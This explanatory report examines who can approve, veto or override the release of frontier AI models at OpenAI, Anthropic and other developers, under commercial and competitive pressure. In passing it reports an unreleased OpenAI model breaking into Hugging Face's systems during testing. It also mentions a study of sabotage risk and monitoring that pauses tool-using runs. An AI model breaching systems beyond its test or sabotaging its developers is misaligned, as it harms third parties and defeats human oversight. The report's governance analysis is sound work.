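# Who decides whether a frontier AI model is released: committees, vetoes and independent risk functions under commercial pressure

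## How a model release is decided and where commercial pressure enters

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what existing systems can do. The companies that build these models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), largely decide for themselves whether a new one is safe enough to release. This release decision also covers the form in which the model is made available, who can use it, and what safeguards apply. In an ordinary software company, the chief executive or someone they appoint would make the decision. At frontier developers, internal committees, board committees and outside evaluators are also involved, but outsiders often cannot tell whether these bodies can stop a launch or only comment on it.

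Developers set out their release procedure in a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and decision rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is detailed enough to follow a model through most of that procedure. OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May, but by August it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

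### From finished training to launch

OpenAI first runs evaluations, which test what the model can do, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It reaches Critical when it opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and sets in advance the scores that indicate the model may have crossed a threshold. Slower "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies, check the automated results. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, since a determined attacker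 may get around refusals. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what users might later get the model to do.

The next step is a written risk assessment, which at OpenAI consists of two documents. The Capabilities Report holds the test results. The Safeguards Report lists the ways this deployment could lead to severe harm, matches safeguards to each, gives the evidence that they work, and estimates the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Residual risk is rarely zero, so somebody has to accept or refuse it, and the rest of the process is about that decision. A safety case is a more demanding kind of document. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines it as a comprehensive, structured argument from evidence, of the sort that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI describes it as something to build towards.

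Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also states that the SAG makes a recommendation and the company's leadership then decides. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of board members, provides later oversight. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said in an interview in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release.

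A real launch is less linear, because "release" covers several things. In internal deployment, a company's own employees use the model for practical work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats this as a separate stage between research and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A limited release goes to selected customers, and a public release to almost anyone. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's numerical parameters, so anyone can run and alter a copy that the developer cannot recall. OpenAI therefore treats releasing an existing model's weights as a change that may mean the earlier reports no longer apply.

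These forms give decision-makers more to debate than whether to release a model. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* recounts that Anthropic at first said it would not publicly release its model Mythos because it was too good at finding software bugs, then released a version of it several months later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, designated the company's Astra model Critical in cybersecurity and tied its release to stronger safeguards. An objection that seems to be about whether to launch may be about who gets access and when.

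### What an objection can do

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on a Tuesday. The Friday before, the head of risk learns that the filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens misses one in fifty rephrased questions. She recommends in writing that the company delay the launch three weeks to fix the filter.

If the reviewer's role is advisory, the chief executive can read her memo, disagree, and launch the model on schedule. If she holds an approval right, the model cannot launch until she says yes, so she can block it by withholding her signature. The launch would also have to wait if she were ill or the testers ran late.

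A veto looks much the same on the Friday, but the launch goes ahead on Tuesday unless she stops it. She objects in time, and the model waits. Had the testers found the fault on Wednesday, however, her objection would have come a day after launch. Silence and delay work against the people who want to launch if she has an approval right, but against those who want to stop the launch if she has a veto.

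An override is a decision by a higher authority to go ahead despite a refusal or contrary advice. Here the head of risk refuses, the board meets on Monday and decides that the company can accept one failure in fifty, and the model launches on Tuesday after all. Her refusal has still made the directors accept the residual risk under their own names. The value of such a refusal depends on who may override it. If the chief executive can do so alone, an approval right is little stronger than advice, except that he has to put his disagreement in writing.

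Ordinary language blurs the difference between a veto and advice. The Independent described Kolter's committee as a panel that can stop OpenAI's releases, while Kolter spoke of requesting delays. The power to stop a release is a veto, but a request to delay one is advice unless some other rule obliges management to comply.

### How the pressure reaches the chief executive

Revenue is the most direct channel, because a chief executive can see within weeks how the newest model has affected it. OpenAI's sales surged after the launch of GPT-6 in September 2026. GPT-6.2 then had a lackluster debut, and the company ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue (a year's sales projected from current subscriptions and recent usage), nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal story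 carried by Hindustan Times, attributes this account to unnamed people. On the record, chief financial officer Sarah Friar had given a figure only for the end of the third quarter, also close to $50 billion. The unnamed people blamed a weak model rather than a withheld one, so the episode does not show how much revenue a safety delay would cost.

Even the $50 billion figure depends on how sales are counted. Some outlets had put it near $70 billion in September. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI年化收入剑指700亿美元，企业业务成引擎*, relayed the explanation that investors had tried to apply Anthropic's method, which treats sales through cloud providers differently.

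The other OpenAI figures need similar care because the company has no listed shares and files no public quarterly accounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* relied on one unnamed person for the third-quarter revenue, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) took the operating loss from a report in The Information that cited one source. Anthropic's numbers come from the amended prospectus for its share listing, as summarized in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A US prospectus must contain audited annual accounts, but the later quarters may be unaudited, so it is safest to treat Anthropic's third-quarter figures as unaudited.

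| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $16.96 billion | OpenAI: one unnamed source, in The Straits Times. Anthropic: its filing, in The Tech Portal |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion | $567 million | OpenAI: one unnamed source, in PYMNTS. Anthropic: its filing |
| Money in hand, end of September | over $130 billion | $131.8 billion | OpenAI: company statement, unaudited, in Hindustan Times. Anthropic: its filing |
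| Spending commitments | about $750 billion, for computing, by 2030 | about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing | OpenAI: press report without a stated source, in Hindustan Times. Anthropic: its filing |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion | about $1.5 trillion, fully diluted | OpenAI: latest funding round, in Hindustan Times. Anthropic: offer price in November, in The Tech Portal |

Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, reported in the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, is weak evidence of commercial pressure. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* explains that $72.4 billion of the loss was an accounting charge on instruments that convert into shares, which grew because Anthropic's valuation grew.

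Fundraising and share listings make investors a second audience, and they react quickly. OpenAI recently cut the size of its funding round and its target valuation, and it has postponed a listing until 2027. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some investors lowered their estimate of Anthropic's value from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, after the company disclosed some financial details at an investor event. Anthropic then raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promising that day that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure". The promise is his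 alone. Public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, who hold 50.1% of the vote, so market pressure has to work through the share price and the cost of raising more money.

Rivals' launch dates matter because customers can switch. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) attributed part of Anthropic's slower third quarter to unpopular models of its own and an impressive one from OpenAI. He also concluded that Anthropic will slow development only if the whole industry does. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its recent pause in training hurt its competitive position, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. The article also reports that Anthropic delayed the first phase of training for new models by six weeks,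 so competition evidently does not rule out every unilateral delay.

The Preparedness Framework covers this situation. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it rigorously confirms the facts, the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, it admits the change publicly, and it remains more protective than the rival. These conditions are real constraints, but under this rule another company's launch can still become an argument in OpenAI's own risk assessment.

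Customers and computing bills both add to the pressure to release a model. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that most of its income comes from usage. A large buyer who was promised a better model and did not get it can therefore use less. Public events also create promises. On the eve of its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports. Anthropic also has to book much of its computing capacity years ahead, before it knows how much customers will use. It has $69.8 billion in commitments due within twelve months, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

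Commercial pressure reaches furthest down the company through staff equity. Anthropic's employees, except the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, while most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. The shares opened a third above the offer price, later fell below it, and by December stood 45% above it. People who test models or write risk reports presumably hold some of these shares, so a postponed launch during the waiting period could cost them money.

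This evidence supports only limited conclusions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a suit in which California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", but the allegation is unproven. Both companies hold around $130 billion and go on selling their existing models while a new one waits, so a three-week delay would threaten their position relative to each other but not their survival. OpenAI wrote in November that its new safety requirements slow its releases.

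Commercial pressure can also enter before a decision reaches the chief executive. The SAG commits to making its recommendations as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible while still mitigating severe risk. This is sensible for a busy company, but it also means that the people who assess the risk have to consider the launch schedule before anyone has overruled them.

### One decision-maker or several

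There are reasonable arguments for leaving the decision with one person. A single executive can act within hours, which matters when a fault appears after launch and the company has to withdraw the model. Someone who signs alone is clearly responsible and cannot claim to have relied on other signatories, so he has a strong reason to read the report. The chief executive is also the only person who sees the security findings, legal advice, finances and talks with governments together, while a specialist committee may see only its own part.

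The case for sharing the decision starts from the same facts. All the pressures described above fall on the person with the full picture. That picture may be less complete than it looks, because the information comes through subordinates who know which answer would be welcome. The people who would suffer from a severe accident are mostly outside the company and have no say in the trade-off.

The value of involving more people in a release decision depends on what sort of mistakes the chief executive is likely to make. If the mistakes are random, a few competent colleagues will catch some of them, but the decision will take longer. If the chief executive tends to err towards launching, colleagues help only to the extent that they are not under the same pressure. Five vice-presidents with the same shares and the same bonus add perhaps some expertise but little restraint. Making one person answerable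 for every launch is also compatible with giving someone else the power to stop it.

Whatever the committees are called, it helps to ask whose approval a launch needs, who can stop it, and who can remove the person who says no. At the invented company, an approval right would mean that the launch needs the head of risk's agreement. A veto would let her stop the launch, but if someone can override her, the veto would hold only until that person disagreed.

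The answer to the third question can make the answers to the other two irrelevant. If the chief executive can dismiss the head of risk and quickly appoint a more agreeable successor, he can get around her veto. He could also weaken her without dismissing her, by cutting her staff, moving the testers to another department, or leaving her out of the meeting where the launch date comes up. In an Associated Press story about Kolter carried by The Independent, Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, said he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's committee could hire staff.

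## Who has the final say at the leading developers

At OpenAI, the same person appoints the reviewers and makes the release decision. The other large developers have different committees and job titles, but their safety frameworks mostly follow the same outline, in which staff assess the risk and executives decide whether to release the model.

### OpenAI's decision rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025, gives all final decisions to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person accepts any residual risk, decides whether each deployment goes ahead, and provides the resources for the safety work.

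The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) itself approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. It also decides doubtful cases of whether the framework covers a model, and it can ask for deeper testing when a model may be close to Critical. It determines whether a model has reached High or Critical, which in turn determines the safeguards the framework requires. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the chief executive can overrule that finding. The SAG's role in release decisions is clearly advisory, because leadership "can approve or reject" what it recommends.

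OpenAI adds that the SAG cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by prolonging the debate. Leadership can decide without the SAG taking part. If management had to wait for its advice, an advisory body could gain something close to an approval right. Suppose the invented company from the previous section used OpenAI's rules, and its head of risk chaired the advisory group. On Friday she could ask for another round of tests on the faulty filter, but the chief executive could still launch on Tuesday without waiting for the results or her recommendation.

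There is a reasonable case for the filibuster rule, because without it a committee could block a launch by never finishing its work, even though nobody had decided to give it a veto. Emergencies are a weaker justification, since the framework already has a fast track for them. When a risk of severe harm develops quickly, the SAG can process a report urgently while its chair coordinates with leadership. The rule also applies to ordinary launches, where the schedule would be the usual reason for not waiting.

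Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI says this combines continuity with fresh perspectives, which is plausible. It also means that a chief executive who finds a member too cautious can let the appointment lapse within a year instead of dismissing them. The choice of chair matters even more, because the chair makes any final decisions the SAG needs and can determine what the group recommends even when most members disagree.

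OpenAI's board sits above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. No other power in the appendix can override the chief executive's choice. However, OpenAI does not require the directors to see the file before launch. If the board reverses a decision after launch, OpenAI can still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights.

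OpenAI's disclosure rules give the SAG's advice a little more weight than its formal status suggests. The company keeps a record of the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. Staff may therefore find out if the chief executive rejects the advice. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for deploying, but it does not promise to publish the SAG's recommendation, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the group agreed.

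### From a ceiling to a judgment

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and a dedicated Preparedness team, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Its release rule was stricter than the current one. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The April 2025 version removed the low and medium levels, and it allows OpenAI to release a model with High capability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

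OpenAI had a technical reason for the change. It used to measure the effect of safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now calls flawed. Refusals can look like safety in such tests, so examining each safeguard separately probably gives better evidence. But with a fixed ceiling, a subordinate has a definite breach to point to, while "sufficiently" requires a judgment that is ultimately the chief executive's. Fortune found that some safety and security experts praised the update's clearer risk categories and its attention to new threats, such as models that evade safeguards, while others were worried.

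In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It also sets a firmer rule that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels until further safeguards have reduced that risk. OpenAI must write down why it considers the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold.

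All this produces a better record, but the same person still decides what counts as acceptable. OpenAI refers readers back to the 2025 appendix for details of deployment governance. The only new body is the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which oversees these risks for EU purposes. OpenAI does not say whether this board could stop a launch that the chief executive had approved.

The two documents also differ in who can change them. The SAG recommends amendments to the Preparedness Framework and leadership decides on them, as with a launch. Several people, including the general counsel and the chief information security officer, can propose changes to the newer document, and OpenAI's legal staff run the process. Material changes then go to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", a weaker term than approval, and OpenAI publishes them with its justifications within 30 days. Under either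 document, executives can rewrite the rules they apply unless the directors choose to intervene.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI had expected to revise the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical. In the summer of 2026, before it had done so, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing it. Separately, early evidence suggested that the Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. On August 18 the company told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

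OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was vaguer. The company said it would "evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together, and that it intended to involve outside organizations. It gave no completion date and did not mention who would make decisions.

The appendix of April 2025 appears to remain OpenAI's latest published statement of who decides, as there is no sign that a third version had appeared by mid-November. On September 28 OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify" new safety documentation for training runs. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on November 5 the company released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and rated the model Critical, so the old levels were still in use.

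The 2025 framework makes the SAG responsible for reviewing the reports for every covered deployment. In November, however, OpenAI wrote that its determinations about each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the SAG. The new wording could mean that the review has become optional, but it could equally be casual drafting or refer to the many smaller decisions made before deployment.

Astra also tested OpenAI's rule for halting development, which leaves more room for discretion than it appears to. For each type of Critical capability, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework describes such measures in detail only for High, so OpenAI had to write the stricter standard while it already had a model that might need it. In August OpenAI kept a significant number of Astra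 workloads paused but allowed others to run where they met its new security requirements. This is hard to reconcile with the halt rule unless those requirements amount to a Critical standard, which the chief executive would decide under the appendix.

The August changes shifted one decision from executives to staff. OpenAI now monitors training and testing runs in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and they do not have to persuade an executive first. This is the closest thing to a staff veto in the company's published procedures, but it does not cover launches, and OpenAI does not say who may restart the work.

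The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in July, which the company described as streamlining before a possible stock market listing. Two months earlier, the *Frontier Governance Framework* had included the Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose amendments.

### Anthropic's two signatures and the end of its pause pledge

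Anthropic often revises its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The version history lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of which took effect within about three months in 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025 until the following February, required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to agree on a release. The Responsible Scaling Officer was an employee responsible for ensuring the company followed the policy, with duties that included approving training and deployment decisions. Staff prepared reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, and the two officers then decided whether to release it. Before a release went ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Changes to the policy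 needed the board's approval, after consultation with the trust.

On paper, this arrangement is stronger than OpenAI's in two ways. The second officer must agree to the decision, which is closer to a right of approval than to an advisory role, and management could not amend the policy alone. How much the second officer can restrain the first depends on what happens when they disagree and on who can replace the second officer.

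Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on February 24, 2026. Its main additions are Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's safety goals, and Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all its deployed models. Anthropic's summary of the rewrite doesn't list a change of decision-maker, but it is only a few lines long and could easily omit one. The May 2025 arrangement is therefore good evidence of how Anthropic designed the decision process, but weaker evidence of exactly how it works now.

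The table sets this arrangement beside OpenAI's, with the date of each text.

| Document | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse or question the decision | Who appoints the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 15, 2025) | SAG | Chief executive or a delegate | The board may reverse it; the SSC may review it | Chief executive or a delegate appoints the SAG and its chair |
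| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 28, 2026) | SAG, with outside experts where appropriate | As in the Preparedness Framework | As above, with the Irish company's board overseeing risk for EU purposes | As in the Preparedness Framework |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (May 14, 2025), with the change in version 3.2 (April 29, 2026) | Staff, through written reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2.2) | Board and trust hear of the decision before release (2.2); the trust may request outside review of Risk Reports (3.2) | The trust approves the choice of outside reviewers (3.2) |

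Version 3.2 gives the trust new powers over who checks Anthropic's account of the risk, but it does not let the trust refuse a particular launch. The change avoids a weakness in OpenAI's design, because Anthropic executives who want a favorable review can no longer choose the outside reviewer alone.

The more contested change in version 3.0 concerned a pledge in earlier versions to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the rewrite dropped the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, even when the policy does not require it, and said this had already been true under version 3.0.

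Both descriptions can be correct, because a company can be free to pause without being required to. The new wording gives more power to whoever has the final say. Under the old pledge, an employee who believed the safeguards were inadequate could argue that the company had already committed to pausing. Now the employee has to persuade the people in charge that pausing is a good idea, and they can answer that a competitor is close behind.

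Anthropic's supporters can reply that a company that stops alone may let less careful rivals take the lead without making anyone safer. They can also point to Anthropic's recent six-week delay in training new models. The delay is evidence about its present leadership, but a later employee could infer little from it about what different leaders would do, which is the situation a binding pledge is for. However, the pledge was never as firm as it looked, because the company could remove it by issuing a new version.

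Even under a strict rule, someone must decide whether it applies, and when measurements don't settle the matter, that person has much the same power as the person who signs the release. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required a written case that the company had dealt with the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic said that ruling this threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and involved assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users or developer.

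### The other large developers

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists accountability and conditions for halting development among the elements that company policies share. It describes accountability as "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight of how the company carries out its policy. METR cautions that each policy is distinct, and the differences are easiest to see in who receives the safety assessment.

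Under Microsoft's framework of February 2025, staff send the assessment and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, who make the final decision themselves or through delegates. The recommendation must include an argument that the model's benefits outweigh its residual risk. Amazon's framework of the same month requires a report to senior leadership when a model exceeds a critical threshold. The recipients include the head of the team that developed the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership must approve the safeguards before deployment. Meta's framework, also from February 2025, leaves the decision to a leadership team that can approve the release, ask for more tests, or demand further safeguards.

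Google DeepMind relied more on committees. Its February 2025 framework named internal councils that could review and approve the response when a model reached a warning level. xAI's August 2025 framework provided for "risk owners", employees responsible for reducing particular risks. This responsibility does not by itself include the right to stop a launch.

All five texts date from 2025, and later revisions may have moved some of these powers. The arrangements they describe have different weaknesses. At Amazon, the warning goes to the head of the team whose model caused it, although two others see the same report. An arrangement like Google DeepMind's involves more people, which can make it harder to establish afterwards who accepted the risk. Microsoft's officers are easier to identify and work on AI governance rather than sales, but they are still Microsoft employees, and the framework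 allows them to delegate the decision.

### When a rival releases first

Several developers reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor moves ahead without comparable ones. OpenAI's version, whose conditions the previous section set out, is fairly careful.

OpenAI would still rely heavily on its own judgment when applying this provision. Confirming that a rival lacks comparable safeguards is difficult because the rival holds most of the evidence. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI has announced a change, and OpenAI must share information to support its claim that it remains more protective than the rival. The other judgments, including whether the overall risk has meaningfully increased, would go through the SAG to the chief executive as usual.

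The clause rests on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that one company's action adds to what already exists. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a severe biological attack is 1%, and a rival's release of a model without safeguards raises it to 3%. OpenAI's model would add 0.1 percentage points with strict safeguards and 0.3 points with looser ones. Loosening them would therefore add 0.2 points. That is a fifteenth of the current risk, which an executive might reasonably call small, but it is also a fifth of the 1% risk that existed before the rival's launch. If five companies reason this way in turn and each adds 0.2 points, together they add a full percentage point, as much as the entire original risk, even though no single company's change looks large.

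The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits this process but does not prevent it. Two companies with the same clause could not undercut each other indefinitely, because each would have to remain stricter than the other. But a less careful third company with a sufficiently capable model and no such clause could still lead both to lower their standards to just above its own.

A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decision without OpenAI having to acknowledge it publicly. When the SAG judges whether the safeguards for an ordinary launch are sufficient, OpenAI tells it to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. A company that wanted to avoid announcing weaker standards could perhaps reach a similar result by giving this baseline more weight in its normal assessment. There is no evidence that OpenAI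 has done so.

A competitor's release can affect how much protection OpenAI requires for a model, but not how OpenAI classifies the model's capabilities. To decide whether a model reaches High in biology, for example, OpenAI compares the help the model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed, so OpenAI cannot lower a model's classification merely because a rival has released one that is just as dangerous.

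A footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar provision. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The competitor test in version 3.0, as Semafor described it, is broader because it depends on how close the rival is. Even a rival with excellent safeguards could make Anthropic reluctant to pause. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was looser still, since the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

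Clauses like these have a legitimate purpose. If a dangerous capability is already freely available elsewhere, strict safeguards on one more model may inconvenience legitimate users and protect almost nobody. Without such a clause, a company might also quietly abandon the rule the first time a competitor ignored it, instead of announcing an exception. But the people judging whether the exception applies are under the same pressure that the rule was supposed to resist. An outside check on whether the facts about the rival are true and the added risk is really small would answer much of this objection.

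### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares these texts more systematically. It assesses what each of twelve frameworks, published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety, commits its company to do. The 65 weighted criteria are adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

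Governance is the category that matters most for the final say, but a company's overall grade can hide a weak governance score, because in any weighted total detailed plans for testing models can make up for weak rules about who may stop a launch. The governance score, followed by the rules behind it, is therefore a better guide to the chief executive's power. Even clear rules may not restrain that power. OpenAI's filibuster rule is clear about who can decide without whom, but it makes the SAG weaker.

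Grading companies' written policies also misses what they do, and sometimes what they fail to notice. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was not being monitored at the time. According to The Next Web, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Reading the Preparedness Framework would not have revealed that. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, whose lawsuit against OpenAI has yet to be proven in court, counts the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

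A smaller and better documented example comes from Anthropic's own review, in October 2024, of its first year under the policy. The company found that it had completed its latest round of evaluations three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. One set of tests was not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, and said the shorter interval could lead to rushed and poorer work.

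That explanation may well be right, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapses. But Anthropic itself wrote the rule, found the breach, judged how serious it was and relaxed the requirement. A company can also behave better than its published framework. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic delayed its new models after dropping the pause pledge. A score based on the published frameworks would not have predicted either decision.

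## Deciding which releases need approval

A review committee can restrain only the launches that reach it. An executive who expects a difficult review may be able to avoid one by describing the launch as an update, a limited test or an internal tool. The launch then goes ahead without anyone overruling the reviewers or recording a refusal. Even a strong veto can therefore lose most of its value if the trigger, the rule that determines which launches need review, is badly written.

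### OpenAI's coverage rule

OpenAI sets out its trigger in section 3 of the 2025 Preparedness Framework. The framework covers a deployment, whether new or updated, if the model could plausibly reach High or Critical and no existing Safeguards Report deals with the resulting risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use
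- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights, adding major features or letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), if the old reports no longer reasonably apply
- an incremental update, or a distilled model (a smaller model that learns to imitate a larger one), with an unexpectedly significant increase in capability

OpenAI can also apply the framework to a model partway through development if its forecasts suggest the model could cause severe harm before release.

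The rule about frontier models leaves the least room for argument, although it doesn't define a frontier model. The other rules depend on words like "substantial", "significant" and "reasonably". Coverage also depends on what the model can plausibly do, which somebody has to estimate before the automated tests have measured it. OpenAI has already underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face.

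OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether the Preparedness Framework covers a doubtful case, though its role in launches is otherwise advisory. OpenAI does not specify who must bring such a case to the group. A product manager who sees nothing doubtful about an update has no reason to ask, so the SAG may never hear of it.

### Three launches under the rule

Suppose a company that uses OpenAI's rules has sold a text-only model for six months, after its Capabilities Report put the model below High in cybersecurity. The product team now wants to give the model a browser and let it run programs unattended for hours. The same model could then carry out steps that it can now only describe. Whether the company needs a new review depends on how it ran the original tests. Under OpenAI's rules, testers are supposed to use the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds, the software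 that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. The team can fairly argue that the old report still applies if the testers did this with a setup like the new product, but the company needs a new review if they tested the model only through a chat window.

The company then distills its largest model into one that costs a tenth as much to run. If the large model was below High, OpenAI's rules ordinarily require no extra safety measures for the small one, unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. This is sensible for most distilled models, but a company that skips the tests is unlikely to discover an unexpected increase. Running the automated tests on every distilled model would solve most of this problem cheaply. The lower running cost also matters, because an attacker with the same budget can make ten times as many attempts.

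Suppose a partner asks to try the company's next frontier model on 2,000 members of the public in one country for two weeks, before the company has finished its reports on the model. OpenAI's rules contain no exemption for small or temporary tests. OpenAI counts limiting access to trusted users as a safeguard, so a restricted audience may help the company's case in the review, but the review is still required. The phrase "that we plan to deploy externally" leaves a loophole, because the company could claim that the partner is deploying the model and that the test therefore falls outside the rule.

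### Two disputes about the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its partner and investor, faced a similar problem with GPT-4. A joint committee of the two companies, the Deployment Safety Board, reviewed models before deployment. In the spring of 2026, witnesses in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI described two disputes about the board's remit.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated it. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent and wanted safety processes that "we know are being followed reliably". OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of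 xAI, Musk's AI company.

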